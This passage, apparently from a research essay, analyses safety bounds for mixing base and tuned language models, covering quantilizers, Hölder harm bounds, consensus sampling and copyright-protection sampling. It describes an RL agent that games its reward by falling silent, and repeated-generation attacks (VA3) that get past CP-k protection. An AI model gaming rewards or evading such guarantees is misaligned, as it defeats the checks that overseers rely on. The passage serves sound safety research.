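A program can mix models with different vocabularies by first converting their predictions to bytes, the units in which computers store text. The method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* finds all valid token sequences that cover the text so far, where the last token may extend beyond it. The program groups these sequences by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. After "hypot", for example, sequences leading to "hypothesis" count towards "h", and those leading to "hypotenuse" count towards "e".

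This conversion is exact except for any probability that a model gives to token sequences its tokeniser would never produce. For the small OLMo2 model, predicting English text took 0.85 bits per character before conversion and 0.87 after, a very small loss. Covering a text required the model to process an average of only 0.72 extra tokens, but a program that writes byte by byte has to process such extra tokens at every byte.

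The same work averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small base models with different vocabularies. The combination beat the best single model on five of seven tests, including trivia questions from *Jeopardy!*, where it scored 34.7% and the best model scored 32.7%. This is consistent with the limit on arithmetic mixtures that Chan and colleagues derived, which applies to choosing one model for the whole answer, not to averaging at every byte.

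Working in bytes also changes the probability that a geometric mixture gives to a whole answer. If "ac", "bd" and "be" were single tokens in the earlier example, the program would normalise only once, and the token-by-token mixture would give "ac" 62.5%, the same as the whole-answer mixture. Splitting the three texts into bytes would return that figure to 50%, even though each model's probability for each text stayed the same. A full specification of a token-by-token mixture therefore includes the units in which the program writes, as well as the two models and λ.

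The whole-answer mixture doesn't depend on these units if each model's probability for a text is summed over all the token sequences that spell it. But approximating the mixture in bytes is slow. With ten particles, Chan and colleagues' byte-level method took 76 to 155 seconds per answer, compared with under 5 seconds for their token-level method.

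## What bound on harm a mixture supports

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its reference distribution, whatever that distribution is. A designer who uses a mixture as the reference therefore needs to know how harmful the mixture is. A new mixture has no track record, but the base and tuned models may each have one. For a whole-answer mixture with λ between 0 and 1, those two records give an upper bound on the mixture's expected harm, though the bound loosens as the models disagree more.

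### A bound from two track records

There seems to be no published bound of this kind for logit mixtures, but one follows in a few lines from Hölder's inequality. The inequality is that, for two lists of non-negative numbers a and b, the sum of a^(1−λ)·b^λ is at most (sum of a)^(1−λ) times (sum of b)^λ. Let C0, C1 and C_λ be the expected harm of the base model, the tuned model and the mixture, and let c(y) be the harm of answer y.

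1. By definition, C_λ = Σ p0(y)^(1−λ) · p1(y)^λ · c(y) / Z.
2. Because c = c^(1−λ) · c^λ, each term of the sum equals (p0(y)·c(y))^(1−λ) · (p1(y)·c(y))^λ.
3. Applying Hölder's inequality to the lists p0·c and p1·c gives

C_λ ≤ C0^(1−λ) · C1^λ / Z

*Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) uses the same inequality to limit how much tokens outside a chosen set can contribute to Z. If the harmful answers are those outside the set, and each counts as one unit of harm, dividing that limit by Z gives a special case of the bound on harm. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) applies Hölder's inequality to a related problem, bounding losses under one distribution by losses under another.

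For example, suppose the base model produces harmful output once in 100 draws and the tuned model once in 100,000. At λ = 0.5, the numerator is one in about 3,200. If Z is 0.5, the mixture produces harmful output at most once in about 1,600 draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses this mixture does so at most 6.3% of the time.

The bound is exact if tuning changed the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor. In the earlier example, the base model complies with the request 95% of the time and the tuned model 0.01% of the time. At λ = 0.5, Z is 0.23 and the bound is 4.2%, which is the mixture's actual rate of compliance.

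Each prompt has its own Z and harm rates. Applying Hölder's inequality a second time, across prompts, shows that the bound also holds for average harm rates if Z is replaced by its smallest value across the prompts.

### The price of disagreement

Z is at most 1 for these values of λ, so dividing by it loosens the bound. Its size depends on the Rényi divergence between the two models, a measure of disagreement related to KL divergence:

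D_λ(p1 ‖ p0) = −log Z / (1−λ), or equivalently Z = exp(−(1−λ) · D_λ(p1 ‖ p0))

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) includes two properties that help to estimate Z. First, for λ below 1, D_λ is never larger than the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, so Z is at least exp(−(1−λ)·KL). A designer can estimate that KL divergence by sampling answers from the tuned model and scoring them with both models. Second, (1−λ)·D_λ is a concave function of λ, so Z at any λ between 0 and 1 is at least the square of Z at λ = 0.5. Measuring Z at λ = 0.5 therefore bounds the damage for every λ in that range.

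The table uses the harm rates from the example above and assumes a KL divergence of 10 over whole answers. The last column is for an answer that the base model gives 1,000 times as often as the tuned model does. It lists the minimum factor by which the mixture raises that answer's frequency above the tuned model's.

| λ | Numerator of the bound | 1/Z, at most | Mixture's harm, at most | Quantilizer's harm at q = 0.01, at most | Gain for the rare answer, at least |
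|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.032% | 148 | 4.7% | no useful limit | 32 |
| 0.75 | 0.0056% | 12 | 0.069% | 6.9% | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.0020% | 2.7 | 0.0054% | 0.54% | 2.0 |

A mixture close to the tuned model has a useful bound on harm but recovers little of what tuning made rare. A mixture at λ = 0.5 recovers much more, but its bound is useless unless Z is far larger than the KL divergence implies.

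### How mixing can raise harm

A small Z can also make the mixture itself more harmful than either model. Suppose there are three possible answers and only the last is harmful. The base model gives them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and the tuned model gives them 1%, 98% and 1%. At λ = 0.5 the weights are 0.099, 0.099 and 0.01, which add up to 0.208, so the mixture gives the harmful answer 4.8% of the time, compared with 1% for each model alone. As in the earlier web-page example, which is more extreme, the Hölder bound is exact here.

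Research on combining forecasts treats the same effect as an advantage. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Averaging their probabilities leaves the third bed at 49.98%, but the geometric mixture raises it to 94.6%, which is much more sensible.

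The experts gave low probabilities because they had looked under the beds, but a tuned model gives low probability to text in the style of a web page because it was trained on a different format, which isn't evidence that the text is harmful. When each model gives low probability to the other's harmless answers for reasons like this, the mixture shifts probability to the remaining answers, just as it would if the low probabilities reflected real evidence.

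The geometric mixture works as a safety measure when one model assigns the harmful answer a very low probability and the models agree about the other answers. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The equal-weight geometric mixture gives it about 3%, while an average of the probabilities would give it 25%.

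Chan and colleagues place both mixtures in a wider family of rules. Rules from the minimum of the two probabilities up to the geometric mean require consensus, because an answer gets no probability if either model gives it none. The arithmetic mean and the rules beyond it, up to the maximum, provide coverage, because an answer keeps some probability if either model gives it any. The table applies four of these rules, with equal weights, to two invented cases. The left column uses the pair of models with three answers. The right column has one harmless answer and one harmful answer, which the base model gives 10% of the time and the tuned model 0.001%.

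| Rule, before normalising | Harm when the models disagree about harmless answers | Harm when only the base model is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 33.3% | 0.001% |
| Geometric mean | 4.8% | 0.11% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Maximum | 0.5% | 9.1% |

The order of the rules reverses between the columns, so the safest rule depends on whether the models disagree mainly about harmful answers or mainly about style and format.

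### Long answers

Disagreement between the models accumulates with length. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence adds up over independent parts, so the parts' values of Z multiply. If each token's prediction didn't depend on the earlier text and Z_t were 0.98 at each of 500 tokens, Z would be 0.98 to the power 500, or about 0.00004. The bound would then be about 24,000 times its numerator, too large to place any limit on harm at the rates in the earlier example.

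The token-by-token mixture divides each answer's weight by the product of the Z_t along its path, so a safe bound has to use the smallest such product among the harmful answers. Here too, the mixture can produce harmful answers more often than either model does. Suppose both models give a 500-token harmful answer a probability of one in a million and agree on the probability of each of its tokens. If they disagree about the alternative tokens enough to make Z_t 0.98 at every step, the mixture produces that answer in about 2.4% of draws.

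Real models probably don't disagree this evenly. Measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest that the later Z_t in harmful answers may be close to 1. Balsubramani tracked a similar product while GPT-2 wrote a text, using the model's predictions under ten prompts about the history of different countries. The predictions agreed almost perfectly on "to" after "According", and much less on proper nouns and other content words. Part of that difference arises because the measure also falls when all the predictions are uncertain. Still, a few tokens may account for most of the loss, so a designer has to compute the product over complete answers rather than estimate it from a handful of positions.

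A program can sample the whole-answer mixture exactly by drafting answers and discarding some of them. The share it keeps is Z, and dividing by Z is also what loosens the bound. If that division makes the bound 24,000 times looser, the program needs about 24,000 drafts for every answer, so anyone running it would soon notice the problem.

### Beyond the tuned model

Above λ = 1, Hölder's inequality reverses, so C0^(1−λ)·C1^λ/Z becomes a lower bound on the mixture's harm instead of an upper bound. Suppose there are three answers and only the third is harmful. The base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 49.9999% and 0.0001%, and the tuned model gives them 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%.

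| λ | Harm |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.0001% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

Tuning made the harmful answer 1,000 times more likely, perhaps because raters liked it, and extrapolating to λ = 2 applies that increase again. Both models look fairly safe in tests, but the mixture gives the harmful answer more than a third of the time.

Comparing average harm rates wouldn't reveal the danger. If the base model also gave a different harmful answer 1% of the time, and tuning almost eliminated it, tuning would appear to have reduced harm tenfold. A designer might reasonably expect λ = 2 to reduce harm further, but the harm rate would still be about 38%. Extrapolating is safe if tuning made every harmful answer less likely. Because Z is at least 1 when λ is above 1, the mixture's expected harm is then no higher than the tuned model's. But checking every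 harmful answer is much harder than checking an average.

Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning have this problem at any strength. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same three-model formula and writes it as a product of powers, with a negative exponent on the small base model. Hölder's inequality gives an upper limit only when all the exponents are positive, so knowing how harmful each of the three models is on its own doesn't bound the harm of the combination.

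### Choosing one model at random

The whole-answer arithmetic mixture picks one model at random and uses it to write the entire answer. Its expected harm is exactly (1−λ)·C0 + λ·C1 for answers of any length, so no inequality is needed. The mixture also keeps each model's coverage, scaled by that model's weight. If the base model produces a good answer once in 50 draws on average and λ is 0.9, the mixture produces it at least once in 500.

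However, the mixture only dilutes the base model's harms. If the base model is harmful once in 100 draws and the tuned model once in 100,000, the mixture at λ = 0.9 is harmful about once in 1,000. Reducing that to once in 10,000 would take a λ of about 0.991, and the base model would then write fewer than one answer in 100.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare averaging models' probabilities to a random dictatorship, in which one member of a group is chosen by lot and decides alone. If that member's preferences conflict badly with everyone else's, the others can lose a lot. In the paper, a model is better off if it gives a higher average log-probability to the group's outcomes than to its own. By this standard, averaging probabilities can never make some models better off without making others worse off,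 but a geometric mixture can make every model better off if there are at least three possible outcomes. However, the standard rewards answers that the models have in common, whether or not they are harmful.

The exact formula for harm doesn't apply if a program averages the two models' probabilities at every token. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that this generally gives whole answers different probabilities than picking one model for each answer would. It can even create harm that neither model produces alone. Suppose the base model always opens with "a" and continues safely, while the tuned model always opens with "b". The tuned model would continue harmfully after "a", but it never writes "a" itself, so ordinary tests don't reveal this. Averaging with equal weights at every token opens with "a" half the time and then follows the tuned model half the time,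 so a quarter of the answers are harmful, whereas picking one model for the whole answer produces no harmful answers.

### Harm relative to coverage

The ratio h/g of harmful to good answers matters most for a quantilizer, because it caps the chance of harm when q = g. Neither kind of mixture automatically lowers this ratio.

For the arithmetic mixture, h/g always lies between the two models' ratios, so on any single prompt the better of the two models is at least as good a reference as the mixture. The mixture is still useful as a hedge if the designer doesn't know which model is better on which prompts.

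In the whole-answer geometric mixture, Z divides both h and g, so it cancels out of h/g. If tuning multiplied the probability of every harmful answer by one factor and that of every good answer by another, the mixture's ratio is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' ratios, so it too is no better than the better model's. In the earlier example where both models had a ratio of one half, this assumption implies that every mixture of them would also have that ratio.

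The geometric mixture can do much better if the two models are harmful in different ways. Keep that example's totals, but suppose there are two harmful answers:

| | Base model | Tuned model | Weight at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000032 |
| Harmful answer B | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000010 |
| Good answer | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.00063 |

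The harmful weights now add up to 0.0000042, and h/g falls from 1/2 to about 1/150, because each model assigns almost no probability to the other's harmful answer while both assign some to the good one. If the models shared their harmful answers and had different good ones, the mixture would be a worse reference than either model.

The case for a geometric mixture depends on whether base and tuned models fail in different ways, and the limited evidence isn't encouraging for harmful requests. Once a harmful answer has begun, both models continue it in much the same way, so the tuned model's rare failures may be largely the base model's ordinary failures, each made less likely by a similar factor. No study seems to have compared the two models' harmful answers to check this. The prospects may be better for faults that tuning introduces, such as flattery, which the base model is presumably less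 likely to produce.

For the token-by-token mixture, the normalisers don't cancel because harmful and good answers follow different token sequences, so the ratio also depends on where the models disagree.

### Measuring the harm directly

A designer can avoid these inequalities by sampling from the mixture and counting the harmful answers. This works for any λ and either kind of normalisation, and it measures the distribution the program uses. One measurement also covers every utility function that might later rank the answers, whereas testing a finished quantilizer covers only the utility function it uses.

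A bound on the rate of harm must be very low to be useful, which makes it hard to confirm. Even a bound of one in 10,000 takes the roughly 30,000 harmless samples calculated earlier. If the samples come from many prompts, the result describes the average over those prompts, and a few dangerous prompts may account for nearly all the harm.

Small tests miss such cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, and find that the largest probabilities observed grow predictably with the number of queries. They use this to forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. In *Estimating Tail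 Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), repeated sampling at temperature 1 eventually produced harmful answers to significantly more queries, even from models considered safe. The paper calls plain repeated sampling infeasible at scale and proposes a method that needs fewer samples.

Anyone running a logit mixture can compute the exact probability of any answer, so a tester can estimate how often the mixture gives harmful answers by sampling from the base model, where they are more common. The tester weights each harmful answer by its probability under the mixture divided by its probability under the base model. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in 100 draws and the mixture once in 10,000, then 10,000 draws yield about 100 harmful answers from the base model but only about one from the mixture. The estimate is good if the weights are fairly even. It fails for answers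 that the base model almost never gives and the mixture gives much more often, like the harmful answer in the extrapolation example, so a tester should also sample from the tuned model and the mixture.

No sampling method deals with harm that is both extremely rare and extremely large. An answer with a probability of one in a billion and a harm of a trillion units adds 1,000 units to the expected harm, but it would never appear in a realistic test. The guarantee requires a useful upper limit on hidden costs, and one commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that such a limit exists.

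### Optimization before the quantilizer starts

A quantilizer's bound on harm is relative to its reference distribution, and a mixture already differs from the base model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) defines a "Boltzmann optimizer", which multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by exp(k·g) and normalises, where g is the value the agent assigns to the outcome and k is its optimizing power. If the base model is the initial distribution and the implicit reward is g, the Boltzmann optimizer is the whole-answer geometric mixture with k = λ. Raising λ therefore optimizes more strongly for whatever tuning rewarded.

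Cross and colleagues show that a small error in an agent's values can make strong optimization go wrong. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With enough optimizing power, it chooses the crash almost every time. They present such results as a reason to limit optimization, for instance with quantilizers. Their theorems concern unlimited optimizing power, so they apply much better to very large λ than to values between 0 and 1.

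Together, the mixture and the quantilizer can make an answer up to (p1/p0)^λ / (Z·q) times as likely as it is under the base model. If tuning made an answer 1,000 times more likely, then at λ = 1 and q = 0.01 this factor can reach 100,000. Someone who trusts the base model because it imitates human writing therefore can't assume that the quantilizer makes an answer at most 1/q times as likely as the base model does.

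Choosing λ by a score is also optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes an exact model with five possible outputs, in which one method adjusts a single parameter within a limited budget. When the score's largest error was on an output that was already common, the setting with the best score had a true reward of about 0.04, down from 0.31 before any adjustment. Limiting the range of λ would not by itself prevent the same mistake.

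### Whether quantilizing adds anything

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn objects that selecting more strictly among the outputs of a model that imitates people increases danger along with capability, and requires many samples. Jermyn suspects that the computation would be better used to train larger models for longer.

The commenter who replied expects the statistical trade-off between safety and selection to matter less than whether the training distribution was safe to begin with. To reduce the computation spent on sampling, a developer could train a student model on the selected answers and then draw only one answer from it per prompt.

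Moving λ shifts the whole distribution, so mixing can make a rare answer much more common without any extra draws, though it requires running a second model. In the example with two harmful answers, the tuned model would need about 50,000 draws on average to produce the good answer, while the mixture at λ = 0.5 would need fewer than 1,600. But no bound like the factor 1/q limits how much this shift can raise the probability of a particular harmful answer. The commenter's main concern, that the starting distribution isn't safe, applies fully to a mixture, whose harm depends on both models and on how they disagree.

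Experiments could help to settle this, but none seem to have run a quantilizer on a mixture of a base and a tuned language model. The agents in Carey's control tasks learned from recorded demonstrations and could only approximate the top slice, which Carey names as a possible reason they might fall short of the guarantee. A language-model quantilizer would avoid part of that approximation error by sampling directly from its reference distribution.

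In the closest experiment, by Chawla and colleagues, a judge picked the safest of three partly mixed answers. The 1/q bound doesn't apply to those answers because they weren't random draws from a reference distribution.

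## Combining models by agreement: methods built to give guarantees

Averaging logits always produces an answer, but the Hölder bound on its harm loosens as the models disagree more. Other researchers chose a guarantee first, then derived a sampling rule that provides it. Their methods rely on agreement between models, and most accept somewhat less varied output, or sometimes decline to answer, to get a stronger bound.

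### The minimum of two models

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They split the data so that each work appears in only one half, then train a model on each half. A model that never saw a work should almost never reproduce it, so an answer that both models find fairly likely is probably not a copy. They combine the two models over whole answers, either with the geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 or by taking the smaller of the two probabilities:

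p_min(y) = min(p0(y), p1(y)) / Z

Both rules work for any two models, including a base model and its tuned version.

p_min(y) is the smaller of p0(y) and p1(y), divided by Z, the overlap between the two models (the probability they have in common). It is therefore at most p0(y)/Z and at most p1(y)/Z. This means that no answer is more than 1/Z times as likely as it is under either model, and expected harm is at most 1/Z times that of the safer model.

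The geometric mean has no such limit for single answers, only a guarantee about an average. The mixture's KL divergences from the two models add up to 2·log(1/Z), where Z is now the mixture's own normaliser. To turn this into a limit on rare events, Vyas and colleagues have to assume that the log-ratio between the mixture and each model stays near its average for almost all answers. They add the probability of the exceptions to the bound, so the bound can't be smaller than that probability.

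The example of the noisy neighbour shows the difference:

| | talk | move | poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Tuned model | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Geometric mean | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Minimum | 93.1% | 6.6% | 0.3% |

The geometric mean makes "poison" nearly seven times as likely as under the tuned model, and the minimum makes it 1.4 times as likely. But the minimum also recovers much less of the probability of the harmless answer "move".

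The minimum can give a much better bound than Hölder's inequality. In the earlier example with harm rates of one in 100 and one in 100,000, the Hölder bound was about one in 1,600 for Z = 0.5. For the same two models, the minimum's Z must lie between 0.13 and 0.5, so its harm rate is at most about one in 13,000. But the minimum also does badly when the overlap is tiny. In the earlier case where the models disagreed about harmless answers, Z was 0.03 and the harm rate rose from 1% to 33.3%, the maximum the bound allows.

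To sample, the program draws an answer y from p0 and keeps it with probability p1(y)/p0(y), or always if p1(y) is larger than p0(y). It keeps a share Z of the answers it draws.

Vyas and colleagues also offer an adjustable version, CP-k, which draws answers from any model and keeps one only if that model gives it at most 2^k times the probability that each trusted model does. If CP-k keeps a share ν of the answers it draws, no answer is more than 2^k/ν times as likely as it is under any trusted model. A designer could draw from the base model and use the tuned model as the trusted one. Raising k would then admit more of the base model's unusual answers and loosen the bound by a known factor, whereas changing λ comes with no such bound.

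### Why the copyright bound is easier to satisfy

In one test, Vyas and colleagues trained an image generator on a standard set of small pictures plus many copies of two other pictures. The ordinary model reproduced both. With k = 500, the program rejected only 3.5% of images, and none of 2,000 samples was a copy.

A factor of 2^500 can still give a useful guarantee, because they estimate that a model produces a given picture by accident with a probability of around 2^−7,680. Harm is rarely so improbable. A tuned model that is harmful once in 100,000 draws has a harm rate of about 2^−17, so a factor of 2^k with any k above 17 puts no limit on harm.

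They also combined two language models with 350 million parameters, token by token. The combinations predicted text slightly better than the originals. For the combination that used the minimum, the average bound was 0.23 bits per token, which would allow a factor of about 2,700 over a 50-token answer. Those two models differed only in which half of the data they had seen. A base model and its tuned version may differ more, because tuning changes a model on purpose.

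Even for copyright, the guarantee covers less than it seems to. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy it and still reproduce training data word for word. A user can extract the data a few bits at a time with a fixed series of prompts, or with a single prompt that describes a work's ideas without quoting it. The proof uses a training method designed to fail, but Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023), in *VA3*, attacked image generators protected by CP-k and, by generating repeatedly, obtained infringing pictures with high probability. Cohen notes that *VA3* used a somewhat modified version of the CP-k algorithm, so the original might have held up better. Like the quantilizer's bound, the guarantee applies to each answer separately, so the risk adds up over many requests.

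### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the idea to groups of models, some of which may be malicious. Given n models, the designer chooses s, the number assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. The designer doesn't need to know which models are safe.

1. The program picks one of the n models at random and draws an answer.
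2. It computes the answer's probability under every model.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all n.
4. If it has rejected R answers, it abstains.

In any one round, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the n models assign to it, because the average of all n probabilities cancels. This is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over harmful answers and over R rounds, the chance of harm is at most R times the average chance of harm for the s safest models, and this holds without anyone defining harm in advance.

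Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models' influence amounts to choosing one of R answers drawn from the safe models, or abstaining. This is Best-of-N sampling with N = R, except that an adversary ranks the answers.

The program abstains with probability (1−Z)^R, where Z is the chance of accepting an answer in one round. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least their overlap divided by s. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. Reducing this rate below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the harm bound to 44 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case harm factor.

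They tested consensus sampling on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

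Consensus sampling abstained much more often in the simulations in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), in 72% to 83% of runs. The paper proposes returning one of the rejected answers instead of abstaining. This adds a term to the bound, (1−Z)^R times the fallback's chance of harm, and the term is negligible only if R is much larger than 1/Z. On average, 77% of this variant's responses came from safe models, compared with about 52% of consensus sampling's responses when it did not abstain.

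### Whether a base model and its tuned version qualify

With two models, s can only be 1 or 2. If s = 2, the program accepts every draw, which gives the arithmetic mixture at λ = 0.5. If s = 1, each round outputs answer y with probability min(p0(y), p1(y)), and the chance of harm over R rounds is at most R times that of the safer model. For the noisy neighbour, one round gives "talk" 66.5% of the time, "move" 4.7% and "poison" 0.2%, and abstains 28.5%. Three rounds reduce abstention to 2.3%.

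The harm bound holds for any pair of models, but the limit on abstention requires a majority of the models to be safe, which means both models in a pair. A designer who worries that the base model is harmful can't assume this. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained in different ways to fail more independently. But a tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two may well share a fault learned in pretraining, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of safety.

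Another difficulty is that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, as Kalai and colleagues warn. Z for the minimum is never larger than Z for the geometric mixture, which was about 0.00004 in the earlier example of a 500-token answer. In that example, the program would need at least about 24,000 rounds for a reasonable chance of answering, and the harm bound would grow by the same factor.

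Another drawback, besides abstention, is that a limit on every answer also limits the good ones, so most of what tuning made rare stays rare. Suppose the base model gives a good answer once in 50 draws and the tuned model gives it once in 50,000. Consensus sampling with one round gives that answer at most once in 50,000 draws. The normalised minimum gives it at most about once in 6,700 if Z is 0.13, and the geometric mixture gives it about once in 790 if Z is 0.5.

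When tuning makes every harmful and every good answer less likely, the minimum has the same ratio of harmful to good answers as the tuned model. The ratio can improve when the two models fail in different ways. In the earlier example with two harmful answers, it falls from 1/2 to about 1/200, slightly better than the geometric mixture's 1/150.

Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when answers are short and constrained, such as yes-or-no decisions. To increase overlap, they also suggest having large models give hints to a small trusted model, which would write the answer. Another option is to sample from the small model and keep only valid answers, such as correct proofs. This is a quantilizer whose utility function is 1 for valid answers and 0 for others, with q equal to the small model's probability of producing a valid answer.

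### Agreement among several tuned models

Several tuned versions of one base model fit the assumption better than a single pair of base and instruction-tuned models. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tuned copies of a model on separate datasets, combined the copies' predictions at each token, and trained a new model on the resulting text.

They prove that averaging lets one copy raise a token's probability by itself. If one copy quadruples a token's probability and another leaves it unchanged, the geometric mean at least doubles it, whereas the minimum leaves it unchanged before normalising.

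In one test, two copies both learned to end their answers with a joke, but each learned a different unwanted opening word. The new model, trained on the minimum, kept the joke marker in 94.1% of 320 responses and never used either opening. Consensus sampling over whole answers abstained on every request in the same test. Working token by token avoids these abstentions, but the limit for a whole answer, 1 divided by the product of the Z_t, can then be very loose.

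Another rule changes the starting model's probabilities only where all of its fine-tuned copies moved them in the same direction. The combined model gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of responses, even when three of the four copies had trained on such advice. The rule works because it falls back on the starting model when the copies disagree, and here that model was already instruction-tuned and rarely gave bad advice. With an untuned base model, the fallback could restore the harm the designer wanted to remove.

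### Why a KL penalty towards an imitator can fail

All these bounds compare a combination with other models. But if people trust a base model only because it imitates human writing, the comparison that matters is with the humans. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024; a different Cohen) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

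Suppose a trusted person never presses a dangerous button, and a well-trained imitator presses it 1% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is just 0.01. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because the system sometimes does something the person never does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could press the button every time.

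Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a hypothesis that predicts the person well, and alter it so that the person starts maximising reward once some event that has never happened occurs.
2. Until that event, both versions make the same predictions, so no data can tell them apart.
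3. The altered program is longer only because it must describe the event, the reward and a few other details. If these take Δ bits, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour some probability, and an optimizer can switch to that behaviour at a total KL cost of about Δ bits.

The optimizer incurs this penalty only once, however long it continues. More training data helps only by including the simplest events that were previously unprecedented, and the complexity of the simplest event still missing grows extremely slowly as data is added.

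Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, with Mixtral writing the student's lines, and rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms) over a 256-token conversation.

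The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

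The experiment shows that a modest KL budget can allow a lasting change to simple, unhelpful behaviour. However, a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't test the part of the theorem about unprecedented events. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses only 4.6 nats of KL, which leaves less room for such a change, though its bound is still relative to the imitator.

### The pessimistic imitator

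Cohen and colleagues propose regularising towards a different imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it, and doesn't normalise the results. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

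For example, one hypothesis gives "talk", "move" and "poison" probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%, and another gives 60%, 40% and 0%. The imitator chooses "talk" 60% of the time and "move" 18%, never chooses "poison", and asks for help the other 22% of the time.

Leaving out the normaliser restores the guarantee. If the set contains the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any system's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least its divergence from the person, so an upper bound on the first also bounds the second. The set contains the true description at every step with probability at least 1−δ if α is less than δ times that description's initial weight. Because the imitator's probabilities never exceed the person's while the set contains the true description, a quantilizer's bound could also be stated in terms of the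 person's own rate of harm.

A smaller α makes the guarantee more reliable but tends to admit more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of the probability of asking, taken over all steps, is finite, so the probability falls towards zero. The total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

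In a simulation, an imitator learned from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, using about half a million hypotheses about the agent. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, and it asked for help on about 4% of those. The hypotheses included the true description of the agent, which is hard to ensure for human writing.

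For a language model, even rare disagreement between the hypotheses would require a lot of human work. If the hypotheses shared 98% of their probability at each token, a 500-token answer would need about ten requests for help. A mixture of logits would need none, because normalisation removes the disagreement at every token.

No practical version exists for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. A base model and its tuned version would be a poor substitute for such a group, because tuning moves a model away from imitating the people who wrote its training data. Taking the lower of their two probabilities without normalising would still keep harm at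 or below the safer model's rate, but it would not show what those people would have done.
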